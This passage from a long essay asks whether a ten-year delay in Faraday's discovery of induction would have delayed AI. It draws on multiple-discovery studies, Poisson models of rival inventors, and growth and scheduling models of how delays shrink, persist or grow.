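Mokyr also considers substitutes. Without Oersted, inventors might have succeeded with telegraphs that used the chemical effects of a current, which they experimented with well into the 1840s. Without batteries, countries could have extended Claude Chappe's semaphore, a chain of stations that passed a signal from Paris to Toulon in twelve minutes. The semaphore would have kept governments informed but given nobody a reason to study circuits.

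Mokyr's theory leaves out timing, which is a serious gap here. He notes that a probability of invention means little without a period of time, since almost nothing is likely within a day and much more is likely within a century, but he then sets the matter aside. That is reasonable when asking whether China would ever have built a telegraph, but estimating a ten-year delay requires knowing when an invention would have happened.

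### Deep causes and small accidents

Economic historians have had a similar dispute about the Industrial Revolution. In 1977 Nicholas Crafts questioned the usual explanations of why it began in England rather than France. He argued that invention depends partly on luck, so England's lead does not prove that it had the better chances beforehand. David Landes answered in 1994 that so large a change must have had deep causes in the structure of society. He argued that one lucky invention could have happened anywhere, but Britain kept producing and using new machines for decades.

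Both positions can be right, because luck may decide who makes an invention and in which year, while wealth, skills and institutions decide whether others follow. Mokyr's own distinction between macroinventions and microinventions fits this division. *Innovation as economic history* (Nuvolari 2026) describes macroinventions as radical new ideas that owe much to chance and respond only weakly to economic incentives. Microinventions are the small improvements that follow, and they respond strongly. If so, chance could have changed the date of a breakthrough, but the economy would have set the pace of the later improvements. Those improvements would also have come late, but there is no obvious reason the delay would have grown.

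Mokyr thinks Landes goes too far, because political and natural accidents can throw an economy off course. His example is the First World War, after which Europe took three decades or more to return to its earlier path. But a world war is a very large accident, and most of Europe did return.

The economists Paul David and W. Brian Arthur showed how a small accident might have a lasting effect, which they called path dependence. In a simple version of Arthur's model, people arrive one at a time and choose between technologies A and B. Half prefer A by *g*, and half prefer B by the same amount. Each earlier user of a technology also adds *r* to its value, for instance because more people can repair it. Someone who prefers A will still choose B once B's lead in users exceeds *g*/*r*. Until then, the lead drifts up and down with the order in which people arrive. Eventually one technology's lead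 crosses the threshold, and everyone after that chooses it, even if the other would have been better in the long run.

David's example was the QWERTY keyboard. He thought it had survived, although better layouts existed, because typists had learned it and firms had bought it. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied that the evidence for a better layout was weak. They accepted that early events have lasting effects, and that people sometimes regret a choice they could not have known was wrong. But they doubted that people often stay with a technology they know to be worse when switching would make them better off. Mokyr allows that markets may usually pick the best technique available, but adds that the available techniques depend on what people know at the time.

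Path dependence makes it more plausible that a late start would have led to different AI machines, but it doesn't imply that they would have come later. A field that settled on an inferior design would have lost time, but a late start could also have helped it avoid a bad early choice. Path dependence would make a small delay grow only if late starters tended to settle on worse technologies, and nothing in Arthur's model implies that they do.

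### Knowing how it turned out

Everyone who judges what would have happened already knows what did happen. This can lead to hindsight bias, the tendency to see the past as less open than it was. In October 2004, when observers considered the American presidential election too close to call, Tetlock and colleagues predicted in their preface that the result would seem almost inevitable to their readers. Techniques that lost are especially easy to dismiss. In 2001 Mokyr gave the electric car as an example of a technique that people wrongly believed could never have succeeded. Drivers have since bought tens of millions of electric cars.

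The wording of a question can change the answer. Lebow describes an experiment in which he and Tetlock asked foreign policy experts when a peaceful end to the Cuban missile crisis had become inevitable, and when every more violent outcome had become impossible. The two questions logically have the same answer, but the experts saw significantly more room for other outcomes when they thought about the violent ones. Similarly, people would probably name an earlier date if asked when AI became inevitable than if asked when a world without AI became impossible.

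Imagining alternatives in detail reduces hindsight bias, but Tetlock and colleagues also note that people are insensitive to how uncertainties add up in a complex story. For example, suppose a vivid account claims that a late generator delayed the radio industry, which in turn delayed computers. Readers may find the account more convincing as links are added, even though each one makes the whole chain less likely.

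Mokyr's theory is not precise enough to estimate how many years later AI would have arrived. He treats technology as a process of evolution, in which ideas vary and people select among them. Robin Cowan and Dominique Foray warned that such theories allow so many outcomes that they constrain counterfactuals only weakly. Mokyr accepts this for minor features of technology, but thinks that the larger claims still hold if they are not too specific.

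He also admits that a historian can remove a rare event but cannot convincingly replace it with another. For example, we can suppose that Faraday's experiment failed, but we cannot name the lucky discovery that someone else might have made in the 1830s instead. An estimate of the delay may be too long if it leaves out such discoveries, or too short if it keeps every later stroke of luck from actual history.

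## Whether someone else would have made the invention, and how soon

A historian who removes Faraday from 1831 can't name his replacement, but can ask how often past inventors had rivals close behind them. In 1922 the American sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas collected 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made, as far as they could tell, independently. They published the list in a paper called *Are Inventions Inevitable?*

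Ogburn and Thomas worked mainly from histories of science, so their list contains far more science than technology. It has 25 entries on mathematics and 16 on astronomy, but only 13 on mechanical inventions such as the sewing machine, the reaper and the typewriter. Another 18 concern electricity, from the Leyden jar, an early device for storing charge, to the telephone. Electromagnetic induction is missing, although Faraday and Henry discovered it about a year apart.

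Ogburn took the list as evidence that inventions depend mainly on what a society already knows and can make. Once people had both boats and steam engines, for example, somebody was very likely to combine them. But he did not think anyone could work out exact dates this way. He said historians could not explain why the aeroplane had not come ten years earlier, because they could not describe the conditions for an invention fully enough.

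The sociologist Robert Merton had found 261 examples of multiple discovery by 1961. According to *Classics in Historiography of Science*, an essay on his work, Merton proposed that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", and that the cases with only one discoverer are the ones that need explaining. One explanation is that rivals give up once they read that somebody has solved the problem. That must often be true, but it also makes the hypothesis very hard to refute, because nobody can show that no one else would have made a particular discovery.

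Merton thought that individuals mattered. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, describes a scientific genius as someone whose discoveries would eventually have been made by others, but it would have taken many people to make them all. On this view, without Faraday, different people would have made his discoveries at different times.

Merton also warned that such discoveries are inevitable only under conditions that nobody has properly identified. Historians know who solved a problem but rarely know how many others tried and failed. Suppose twenty people work on a problem and each has a 10% chance of solving it. On average two will succeed, and the chance that nobody does is only 12%. With only four people, that chance is 66%. Few people studied electricity in 1831, so the number working on each problem matters a lot.

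### Counting duplicates fairly

Two people on such a list may not have discovered the same thing. Ogburn and Thomas called this their most serious difficulty. They credit both Kant and Laplace with the theory that the solar system formed from a cloud of gas, but note that Laplace's account was more scientific. The periodic table is a harder case. They list, under one entry, three people who arranged the elements by weight in 1864 and two who found the periodic law in 1869. Scerri (2015) treats the table as a true multiple discovery, spread over seven years, and acknowledges that he sides with the sociologists against most of his colleagues in the history and philosophy of science.

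For a study of delay, however, an inexact duplicate counts if the next inventor could have built on it. Carl Gustaf de Laval's steam turbine of 1882 was a different type from the one Charles Parsons invented in 1884, but an engineer who wanted to improve turbines could have started from either.

The problem is more serious if the second inventor knew about the first. Ogburn and Thomas list Galileo among the claimants to the telescope, but Galileo built his after hearing about a Dutch one. Thomas Hancock developed a process for vulcanising rubber only after obtaining a sample of Charles Goodyear's. If Goodyear had failed, Hancock would have had no sample to analyse, so he can't be counted as someone who would have made the invention anyway.

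A list of duplicates also can't show how common duplicates are, because it leaves out every invention that had only one inventor. But official records omit some duplicates. The management scholar Michaël Bikard points out in INSEAD Knowledge that scientists can share credit for a discovery, while the patent system rewards only one team for an invention.

Potter (2025), in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, avoids part of this problem by using a list that other people had made for another purpose. Potter took about 190 major inventions of 1800 to 1970 from a Wikipedia timeline and looked for other inventors of each, excluding those who seemed merely to have copied. For 105 of them, someone else had produced a workable description, made a serious attempt or succeeded. For 72 of the 190 (38%), more than one inventor succeeded or nearly did.

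Seven people in four countries discovered stainless steel without knowing of one another. Inventors in England and Scotland made more than thirty attempts at a reaping machine between 1786 and 1831, the year Cyrus McCormick first ran his in the United States.

The 72 successes and near-successes are better evidence about delay than the full 105. The other 33 include the transistor that Julius Lilienfeld patented in 1926, more than twenty years before Bell Labs made one. Potter reasonably counts it because it shows that somebody else had the idea. But Lilienfeld almost certainly could not have built a working device with the materials of the time, so his patent did not make the transistor's arrival any more certain.

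### A model of chance

In the 1960s the historian of science Derek de Solla Price suggested that chance alone could produce the pattern of single and double discoveries. He imagined a thousand blindfolded people who each reach for one of a thousand apples. Several people reach for some apples, and nobody reaches for others. The psychologist Dean Simonton later developed similar models, in which many people each have a small chance of making a given discovery.

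If the average number of independent discoverers is *m*, the chance that a discovery has exactly *k* of them follows the Poisson distribution:

P(*k*) = *e*^(−*m*) × *m*^*k* / *k*!

Here *e* is about 2.718 and *k*! means 1 × 2 × … × *k*. Nobody makes a discovery at all with probability *e*^(−*m*), and exactly one person makes it with probability *m* × *e*^(−*m*). Among the discoveries that somebody does make, the share with at least two discoverers is therefore

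(1 − *e*^(−*m*) − *m* × *e*^(−*m*)) / (1 − *e*^(−*m*))

For 100 possible discoveries, the model gives these numbers:

| Independent discoverers | Average of 1 | Average of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37 | 14 |
| One | 37 | 27 |
| Two | 18 | 27 |
| Three or more | 8 | 32 |
| Share of discoveries made that have a second discoverer | 42% | 69% |

Potter's 38% corresponds to an average of just under 0.9, close to the one hand per apple in Price's example.

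The model also explains how believers in lone geniuses and believers in inevitability can both find plenty of examples for their old argument. With an average of one discoverer, 37 of the 63 discoveries that people make have no backup, and the other 26 do.

The bottom of the table is more trustworthy than the top, because historians can count doubles and triples but not discoveries that nobody made. Two models can give the same number of doubles and triples but different numbers of missed discoveries. The model used here also gives every discovery the same average, whereas researchers crowd around the problems they think important. The economist Matt Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, reports a study by Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein of laboratories that work out the shapes of proteins. The most popular group of proteins attracted almost fifty times as many results as the median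 group.

### From a backup to a replacement time

A 42% chance of a second discoverer does not measure how soon someone else would have made the invention, because the model counts a rival who was a month behind the same as one who was forty years behind.

Fifteen of Ogburn and Thomas's entries on electricity give dates for at least two people. The first two dates are no more than a year apart in at least eight of these entries, and ten or more years apart in only three. If each gap were how long the discovery would have been delayed without the first person, a ten-year delay in a discovery like induction would be rare.

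The gaps between independent discoveries of the same thing understate replacement times, because a discovery usually stops the search for it. If the average replacement time for some kind of discovery is twenty years, and news of a discovery takes two years to reach everyone who might be looking for it, then about one discovery in ten will have a second discoverer, on average a year after the first. A historian who looked only at these pairs would estimate the replacement time at one year instead of twenty.

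The share of discoveries that have a duplicate is therefore better evidence than the time between duplicates, and it is the evidence Clancy uses. In 1966 Warren Hagstrom asked 1,947 mathematicians and scientists about their current research, and 1.2% had already learned that somebody else had published the result first. If they were halfway through their projects on average, the risk of being beaten to publication over a whole project was about 2.5%. Hill and Stein found a similar rate, 2.9%, for protein structures between 1999 and 2017.

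Suppose a project takes a year and somebody else has a 2–3% chance of finishing the same work in that time. If the researcher drops the project and that chance stays the same every year, there is a 54–67% chance that nobody does the work in the next twenty years. If the project takes two years, and the 2–3% chance covers both years, the figure is 74–82%. By this estimate, the work behind most scientific papers would go undone for decades if the original researchers dropped it.

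Most papers are also unimportant. Clancy suggests the yearly chance of someone else making the invention might be 10% for an important problem, which would reduce the chance of a twenty-year gap to 12%. The chance of a ten-year gap would still be 35%.

The same reasoning works for Potter's inventions, of which 38% had a second success or near-success. If the second inventor typically had about two years to succeed before hearing of the first invention, the average replacement time was about four years, and the chance of a gap of ten years or more was about 9%. If news took five years, the average was between ten and eleven years, and the chance of a ten-year gap was 39%. These figures are rough, because they assume a constant yearly chance of a second success and because some of the near-successes might never have become practical. But they suggest that ten-year replacement times were uncommon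 among major inventions, though not very rare.

They also offer an explanation for a finding that surprised Potter, that the share of inventions with duplicates hardly changed between 1800 and 1970 even though the number of engineers and scientists grew enormously. News travelled much faster by the end of that period, which left less time for anyone to duplicate an invention unknowingly. If the time available fell to a fifth and the share of duplicates stayed the same, inventors must have been replacing one another about five times as fast.

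Clancy thinks that the most fragile ideas are those whose importance becomes clear only afterwards, since few people look for them. Potter replies that duplicates are common even on a list that includes such ideas, though he calls this weak evidence. He counts induction among them, but it may not be a good example. Nobody in the 1820s foresaw power stations, but Oersted's discovery had given physicists a good reason to look for the reverse effect, and the number of people looking determines the replacement time.

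### Discoveries that nobody heard about

The best direct evidence on how soon someone else would have made a discovery comes from discoveries that went unnoticed, because these did not stop others from searching. The English chemist and physicist Henry Cavendish left much of his electrical research unpublished. In the early 1770s he established that the force between electric charges falls with the square of the distance. Charles-Augustin de Coulomb published the same law about twelve years later, in 1785. In 1781 Cavendish found the relation between current and voltage that Georg Ohm published forty-six years later, in 1827.

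Those are long gaps, and they occurred in the study of electricity, not long before Faraday. But Cavendish was exceptionally good at such measurements. He had no battery and no instrument for measuring currents, so he judged their strength by the shocks they gave him. By the 1820s Ohm and everyone else had better equipment, and many people could have found the law that only Cavendish could have found in 1781.

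Mendel reported his laws of heredity in 1865, decades before anyone else, but almost nobody took notice. Then, in 1900, three botanists announced much the same results within months of one another. If the chance of rediscovery had been the same every year, thirty-four years with no rediscovery followed by three in one year would have been very unlikely. The chance must have risen steeply at the end, as more people began to study heredity and learned more about cells.

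Merton also concludes from such cases that independent repetition makes a discovery more likely to be used, because other scientists may overlook it the first time. If a single scientist had made Faraday's discovery in 1835 instead, others might not have read the work, and the delay would have been longer.

These long gaps had little effect on later work. Nobody built on Cavendish's version of Ohm's law, so its absence would have delayed nothing. Genetics would have started in about 1900 even without Mendel. The argument about AI requires a different kind of discovery, one that people used at once and that nobody else would have made for many years. If there have been such discoveries, nobody can observe how long someone else would have taken to make them, because everyone who might have done so already knew about them.

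### How long inventions wait

Another way to estimate replacement times is to measure how long it takes someone to make an invention once it is possible. If someone usually does so within five years, then a missing inventor's rivals should usually make the invention within a few years too.

Jason Crawford, who writes The Roots of Progress, offers a simple model of such waits. In his model, the wait begins only when an invention is technically possible, works well enough to be useful, and has somebody willing to pay for it. Early computing machines, for example, were too slow to be useful, and early threshing machines broke down too often. Once these conditions are met, the wait depends on how many people do research, how easily they communicate, how large the market is and whether society approves. Luck largely determines any one inventor's path, but it has much less effect on the average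 wait.

Crawford considers it normal for there to be a wait of several years for a recent invention, several decades for one from the eighteenth or nineteenth century, and several centuries for anything earlier. His examples include the gap of at least fifty years between Thomas Newcomen's steam engine and James Watt's, and a similar gap between Faraday's work on electromagnetism and the electrical systems of Thomas Edison and George Westinghouse. More than a decade passed between Alexander Fleming's discovery of penicillin and its development into a drug.

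Crawford first became known for asking why the bicycle took so long to invent, but he no longer finds the delay surprising, because bicycles needed better materials and manufacturing than most people realise. He also used to wonder why navies did not signal with something as simple as flags until the late 1700s, until he learned that sailors needed telescopes to read them at a distance. He is not surprised that suitcases went so long without wheels either, because the market was small.

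He says he can't think of a gap the model fails to explain. One of his readers complained that this makes the model hard to falsify. The complaint is fair, because a determined historian can nearly always find another missing part, or another reason why nobody wanted the invention. According to Marginal Revolution, a closer look often turns up an overlooked prerequisite, but in rare cases people could have had a good idea much earlier. On Mokyr's account, surgical anaesthesia is one of those cases.

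The maser, the forerunner of the laser, may also have been possible years before anyone built it. In 1917 Albert Einstein described stimulated emission, in which radiation makes an energised atom or molecule give off more radiation of the same kind. By the 1930s physicists also knew how to sort a beam of molecules by their state. A maser combines the two to amplify microwaves. Charles Townes and his colleagues at Columbia University built the first one in 1954.

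The missing part in this case may have been experience with microwaves, which Townes and many other physicists acquired when they worked on radar during the Second World War. It may also have been the idea itself. Potter (2026), in *Technology as a Search Problem*, describes invention as a search through all possible combinations of parts, materials and natural effects, and cites Clancy's observation that Wikipedia lists 272 named equations. Those alone make about 37,000 pairs and 3.3 million sets of three. Physicists had the ingredients of the maser for decades, but they had to find that combination among a great many useless ones.

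Even when an invention comes long after its first ingredient, someone else might have made it soon after the actual inventor. Townes's maser came decades after the idea of stimulated emission, but he had close rivals. Joseph Weber, another American, described the principle publicly in 1952, and Nikolai Basov and Aleksandr Prokhorov independently developed a maser in Moscow at about the same time as Townes. The idea of stimulated emission could therefore have come decades later without delaying the maser, and without Townes the maser would have come perhaps a year or two later.

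### Potter's survey with Claude

Crawford chose his examples because they were interesting, which usually means that the wait was long. Potter's survey with the AI model Claude is more systematic. Potter asked whether people could have made each of a wide range of inventions earlier, and for most of them the answer was no. Marginal Revolution's view that useful technologies tend to appear quite quickly is based on this survey.

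How reassuring this is depends on how long a delay matters. Marginal Revolution describes the Wright brothers as only just behind the earliest feasible date for powered flight, but they flew about fifteen years after it. Fifteen years is very little in the long history of human flight, but it is longer than the whole delay in the opening question.

One weakness of the survey is that Claude knew when each invention had appeared and what historians had written about it. Historians tend to explain an invention by whatever came shortly before it, so Claude may have mistaken the last improvement before an invention for a necessary one. That would make the waits look too short. But an invention also looks easy once somebody has made it, so Claude may have judged some inventions possible earlier than they were, which would make those waits look too long.

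The survey also covers only inventions that somebody eventually made. If a useful device has been possible since 1850 and nobody has thought of it yet, its wait is already more than 170 years, but it can't appear in the data.

### What a short wait implies

If inventors searched at a steady rate, the average wait for a replacement would equal the average wait for the original. For instance, if three in four inventions appeared within ten years of becoming possible, both waits would average about seven years. In practice a replacement should often come sooner, because rivals are usually partway through the work when the winner finishes. So short waits for original inventions are evidence against the second premise, that nobody else would soon have made a missed discovery.

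But they also support the third premise, that later inventions had no slack. Any invention that appeared less than ten years after a prerequisite would have been late if that prerequisite had come ten years later.

A long wait absorbs a delay only some of the time. Suppose buses come to a stop at random, on average one every ten minutes, and a passenger gets there ten minutes late. If the first bus after the passenger's planned arrival comes fifteen minutes after that time, being late makes no difference. If it comes after five minutes, the passenger misses it and, once there, waits another ten minutes on average, so the journey ends about fifteen minutes late. Over many journeys, the average delay is exactly ten minutes.

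Some inventions wait for a lucky idea after their prerequisites are in place. If that wait was long, a delay in a prerequisite might well have done no harm, because the idea would still have come at the same time. If the wait was short, the idea might have come before the prerequisite was ready and been wasted, and the invention could then have been delayed by more than the prerequisite was. On average, the invention would have been delayed by as much as the prerequisite. Some long waits do absorb delay, because they end when something else arrives, such as radar equipment for the maser or telescopes for naval flags.

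A ten-year delay in discovering induction would not necessarily have delayed Edison's work, which Crawford places fifty years after Faraday's. Engineers could have made up the lost time if they spent part of those fifty years waiting for customers or better materials, but not if every year went into work that could begin only after 1831.

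## When a delay shrinks, persists or grows

People who plan large projects also have to separate necessary work from waiting. In the late 1950s, Morgan Walker of the chemical company DuPont and James Kelley of the computer maker Remington Rand developed the critical path method. A planner lists every task, how long it takes and which tasks must come before it, then finds the chain of dependent tasks that takes the longest in total. A delay to any task on that chain delays the whole project. Other tasks have some spare time, and can start late by that much without delaying the project.

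### Steps of fixed length

The basic method assumes that each task takes the same time no matter when it starts. So does the formula max(0, *D* − *s*) for a prerequisite with *s* years of slack that comes *D* years late.

Aircraft usually spend longer at the gate than they need to, and *Integrating Delay-Absorption Capability into Flight Departure Delay Prediction* (2025) describes how this slack absorbs delays. Suppose an aircraft lands 40 minutes late but has 30 minutes to spare at the gate. It takes off 10 minutes late, and if it has 15 minutes to spare at the next airport, it leaves there on time. Slack adds up over successive stops, so a long chain of inventions with a little slack at each link could absorb a good deal of delay.

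When the delay *D* is larger than the slack *s*, the delay ratio is 1 − *s*/*D*. With eight years of slack, a ten-year delay becomes two years, a ratio of 0.2, and a forty-year delay becomes thirty-two, a ratio of 0.8. So if steps have fixed lengths, small delays shrink proportionally more than large ones, which counts against the argument that a small early delay could have caused a large delay in AI.

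A delay can still spread. A late aircraft may hold up a crew needed on another flight, and the total delay across all flights can be many times the original one even though no flight is later than the first. Generators, transformers, radio and much else depended on induction. If induction had been discovered ten years late, hundreds of technologies might have come up to ten years late, and people would have been much poorer for a while. But AI is only one of those technologies, and its delay would have been at most ten years.

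### Progress that depends on its own level

Research rarely has steps of fixed length, because each discovery can make the next one quicker. Write *x* for everything a field has built up, including its knowledge, tools and trained people, and suppose that its rate of progress depends only on *x*:

d*x*/d*t* = *f*(*x*)

If the whole field stops advancing for a year, it resumes from the same level and therefore at the same rate. It then follows the path it would have taken, one year late.

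LessWrong readers made this point about exponential growth, but it holds for any function *f*, including the hyperbolic growth that one of them suggested as an exception. In the simplest version, the growth rate is proportional to the level:

d*x*/d*t* = *a* × *x*², so *x* = 1 / (*a* × (*S* − *t*))

Here *a* is a constant and *S* is the date at which *x* would become infinite. The growth rate is 1 divided by the number of years left until *S*, so a field that grows by 0.5% a year is 200 years from *S* and one that grows by 5% a year is 20 years from it. No real field becomes infinite, but even in this extreme case a one-year standstill delays *S*, and every milestone between the standstill and *S*, by exactly one year.

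The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Shaping humanity’s longterm trajectory*, distinguishes two ways of reaching the future sooner. An advancement moves the whole future curve earlier by a fixed amount of time. A speed-up compresses the curve, so that people achieve in 100 years what would have taken them 101, and in 1,000 years what would have taken them 1,010. Ord's curve tracks how valuable human life is at each moment, not how advanced technology is, but both changes make sense for any curve. Each has an opposite. With time *t* counted from the moment of the change and *v* for the original curve, they are:

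- Delay: *v*(*t* − *D*)
- Slow-down: *v*(*γ* × *t*), with *γ* less than 1

Ord treats a delay as a flat stretch inserted into the curve, after which everything continues as before. With a slow-down, the delay keeps growing. If *γ* is 0.95, progress that would have taken 195 years takes 205, and progress that would have taken 400 years takes 421. For a ten-year delay in induction to become a fifty-year delay in AI, *γ* would have to be about 0.83. Research would have had to run 17% more slowly on average from 1841 onwards, long after induction was widely known.

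Ord argues that if a speed-up was going to happen anyway, whoever makes it happen now has only brought it forward, which he counts as an advancement. He thinks this is probably true of farming, which people invented independently in at least five parts of the world, and less clearly true of the phonetic alphabet, which they invented only once. Induction also sped up later research, by leading to electrical technology, but by this test Faraday's discovery was an advancement, because Henry was close behind.

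People usually make some progress while they wait for a late speed-up. If they progress at a fraction *r* of the speed they would have had with it, a wait of *D* years delays them by *D* × (1 − *r*) years. For example, a ten-year wait at half speed delays them by five years.

*The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2023) models a delay of this kind, in which all science stops for one year. The economy is unaffected at first, because discoveries take a long time to become useful. Income growth then slows for one year, but doesn't fall to zero, and returns to its old rate. In every later year, people are about 0.25% poorer than they would have been. If incomes would otherwise have grown by 1% a year, this is a delay of about three months. But the model assumes that research fully recovers, so it isn't evidence that research does recover.

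### Losing knowledge instead of time

A fire, a purge or a war can also destroy part of what a field has built up. If the field grows exponentially at a rate *g* and loses a fraction *q* of its level, the time it needs to recover is

delay = ln(1/(1 − *q*)) / *g*

At 3% growth, losing 10% costs about three and a half years, whenever it happens. Under the hyperbolic formula, the cost depends on how many years *τ* were left until *S*:

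delay = *τ* × *q* / (1 − *q*)

Losing 10% with 200 years left costs 22 years, but losing 10% with 20 years left costs only 2.2.

This is the best case for thinking early setbacks matter more, and long-run economic history looks somewhat hyperbolic. *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* argues that both population and economic output grew faster than exponentially for most of known history. World population took more than 1,600 years to double from 300 million, and has grown much faster since. Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) also studied growth over many millennia. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) warns against taking the predicted singularity dates seriously, partly because versions of these models that move in separate steps, as real systems usually do, never become infinite. But early losses take a long time to make up under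 any model in which early growth is slow.

Even so, the delay ratio is 1. A field that loses 10% of its level with 200 years left returns to where it was 22 years earlier, and every later milestone comes 22 years late. The loss looks small next to the delay only because one is a percentage and the other is in years. The opening question gives the initial setback in years, so this kind of growth can't turn a ten-year delay into a fifty-year one.

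### Effort that grows anyway

So far, a field that stops has also stopped growing. But the number of researchers in a field often depends on things outside it, such as population, schooling and government budgets. Suppose that the effort going into a field would grow by 5% a year even if the field stood still, and that reaching a goal takes a fixed total of effort. If a year's effort is lost *n* years before the goal, then the time needed to make it up is about

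delay = *e*^(−*gn*) years

If *g* is 5% and *n* is 70, the final delay is about 11 days. By the time the field nears its goal, it has about thirty times as many people, who can do a year of the early work in less than two weeks.

| Yearly change in effort | Year lost 20 years before the goal | 70 years before | 195 years before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grows by 5% | 4.5 months | 11 days | Half an hour |
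| Grows by 2% | 8 months | 3 months | 1 week |
| Constant | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year |
| Shrinks by 1% | 1.2 years | 2 years | 7 years |

On the 5% assumption, losing all ten years of work between 1831 and 1841 would have delayed the AI of 2026 by less than seven hours. Growth of 5% a year would turn 50 researchers into about 860,000 over 195 years, which is plausible. The result is absurd because it also assumes that 860,000 people can do in an afternoon what 50 people would have done in ten years. Many experiments can't start until someone has seen the result of the last one, and people working at the same time often repeat one another's work. If doubling the effort made progress only about 40% faster, the delay would be about a month. If every step took a fixed amount of time, extra people would make no difference and the delay would be ten years, less any slack.

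The other doubtful assumption is that the effort grows regardless. In practice, people join a field partly because it is doing well. Suppose the pace of research depends both on the field's own level and on an outside influence that grows at a rate *k*:

d*x*/d*t* = *e*^(*kt*) × *f*(*x*)

Only the outside part reduces the delay, and the formula is the same as before with *k* in place of *g*. If *k* is 1%, a one-year delay 70 years before the goal shrinks to six months by the time the goal is reached, and a ten-year delay beginning in 1831 shrinks to about a year and a half by 2026. So even a weak outside trend can remove most of an early delay if it lasts for two centuries.

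Growth economists disagree about how much of long-run growth has outside causes. According to the forum post *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, the most plausible models have diminishing returns to research, so steady growth requires a population that keeps growing. If higher output also increases the population, growth can be faster than exponential, because more people have more ideas, which raise output further. In that case population is part of *x* and a delay persists in full, but if population grows independently of output, the delay shrinks.

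In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) notes that income per head in the leading economies has grown at a constant rate for about 150 years, although the growth of world output accelerated over the past 10,000. He attributes the difference partly to the demographic transition, in which people in richer countries began to have fewer children, so higher output no longer led to more people. If this is right, a general standstill in the Middle Ages would probably have delayed later progress by its full length, while one in the twentieth century might have delayed it by less. Faraday worked between these two periods, but in his case only one discovery is late, and Europe's population in the 1830s hardly depended on induction.

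### A slowdown with a date

The last row of the table shows that a delay grows if the outside influence weakens. The simplest case is a field that grows at a rate *g*₁ until a fixed calendar date and at a lower rate *g*₂ from then on. A year lost before that date has to be made up after it, at the lower rate:

delay = *g*₁ / *g*₂ years

If growth falls from 30% a year to 10%, an earlier delay of one year grows to three years as the field passes the date of the slowdown. Goals that the field would have reached well before that date are still only one year late. Forecasts in which slower growth of compute postpones AI rely on similar arithmetic.

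However, a delay stays the same length if the field slows down when it reaches a certain *level* of progress. Suppose chips improve quickly until their parts are too small to shrink any further. A field that starts a year late reaches this limit a year late, after just as many fast years, so every later milestone also comes one year late. Research is often said to slow down because the easy discoveries come first. That slowdown also depends on level, because the easy discoveries are still available to a field that starts late. For a delay to grow, something that helps the field has to end on schedule whether or not the field is ready, such as a government programme with a closing date or a generation of unusually large university budgets.

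Ord makes the same distinction about the end of humanity. In *On the Value of Advancing Progress*, he asks whether people would be better off if all progress came a year earlier. If humanity lasts until the sun burns out, people would gain an extra year at the highest level they ever reach. If humanity ends because of something it invents, the end would also come a year earlier, and they would gain nothing. Ord compares the first case to an external clock and the second to an internal one. He doesn't say which clock applies, and for technology the answer probably differs from case to case.

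For a ten-year delay to become a fifty-year delay, growth would have to fall to a fifth of its former rate on a date set by outside events and stay there until AI arrived. Slow decades in the middle would make no difference, because only the growth rates at the beginning and end affect the final delay. But the effort going into electricity and computing has grown enormously since the 1830s. Whatever part of that growth came from outside would have shortened delays, so a year lost in the 1830s should have been much quicker to make up later. A slowdown is a more serious possibility for delays that begin during a boom.

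### Missing the window

A passenger whose train is two minutes late may miss a connection and wait an hour for the next one. Pätzold (2019), in *Finding Robust Periodic Timetables by Integrating Delay Management*, counts each missed connection as a delay of one full timetable period, usually 60 minutes. With that period, a two-minute delay that causes a missed connection has a ratio of 30. He acknowledges that the delay is not always exactly one period, and more complicated models allow passengers to take another route.

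For an invention, the equivalent of the connecting train is a window, such as a war in which governments pay for almost any promising device. If a delay of *D* years brings a chance *p* of missing the window, and missing it adds a wait of *W* years, then

expected delay = *D* + *p* × *W*

Suppose a one-year delay carries a 5% chance of missing the window, which would add a wait of 30 years. The technology then has a 95% chance of being one year late and a 5% chance of being 31 years late. The most likely delay, which is also the median, is one year, while the average is 2.5 years. Both figures are correct, so anyone who defends a large delay should say which they mean.

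The average includes only fields that would have arrived in time, so it doesn't show that windows make delays grow overall. Suppose that 20 years of good conditions alternate with 30 years of bad ones. A field due in the good years has a one-in-twenty chance of missing the window if it is a year late, so its expected delay is about 2.5 years. A field due in the bad years would have to wait anyway, so being a year late adds almost no delay. Good years make up 40% of the cycle, and 40% of 2.5 is one, so a one-year delay remains one year when averaged over all possible arrival dates.

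For AI, the higher figure may still be the right one. A historian who knows that a technology arrived before its window closed, perhaps only just, can't average over cases in which it would have missed the window even without the delay. But the historian also has to check how much time was left. If the technology arrived ten years before the window closed, a delay of up to ten years would not have made it miss.

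Missing a window also causes a lasting delay only if the technology needs a window just once. Suppose wartime money pays for the first computers, and business customers then support the industry on their own. A computer industry that missed the war might be decades late, and everything built on it would be late too. But if a field can progress only while the money lasts, catching one window doesn't help for long, because the field stops when the window closes and has to wait for the next one anyway.

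### What a growing delay requires

These cases have a common explanation, which applies to networks of any size. Suppose that a rule *F* gives the date of a later invention from the dates of all its prerequisites, and that it has two properties:

1. If every prerequisite comes *h* years later, the invention comes exactly *h* years later.
2. If some prerequisites come later and none comes earlier, the invention never comes earlier.

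Now let some of the prerequisites be late, none of them by more than *D* years. By the second property, the invention comes no later than it would if *all* of them were *D* years late. By the first, it would then be exactly *D* years late. With **x** for the original dates and **y** for the late ones:

*F*(**y**) ≤ *F*(**x** + *D*) = *F*(**x**) + *D*

So the delay can't grow. Gaubert and Gunawardena, in *The Perron-Frobenius Theorem for Homogeneous, Monotone Functions*, state this for systems with many inputs and outputs. They also report the converse, that among rules with the first property, those without the second will make some difference in dates grow. This is a mathematical result, and it applies to history only as far as some such rule describes it.

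The first property means that the date itself has no effect. *Dynamics of Implicit Time-Invariant Max-Min-Plus-Scaling Discrete-Event Systems* (2026) uses a similar condition to define systems that behave the same whenever they start. It separates times from quantities and requires the quantities to stay the same if every time shifts by an hour. In a field of research, the number of researchers, their budgets and the prices they face would have to be the same for a project starting in 1841 as if it had started in 1831. A window breaks this condition, and so does a slowdown tied to a particular date. Luck also breaks it if its timing doesn't depend on when the project starts, although such luck need not lengthen delays on average.

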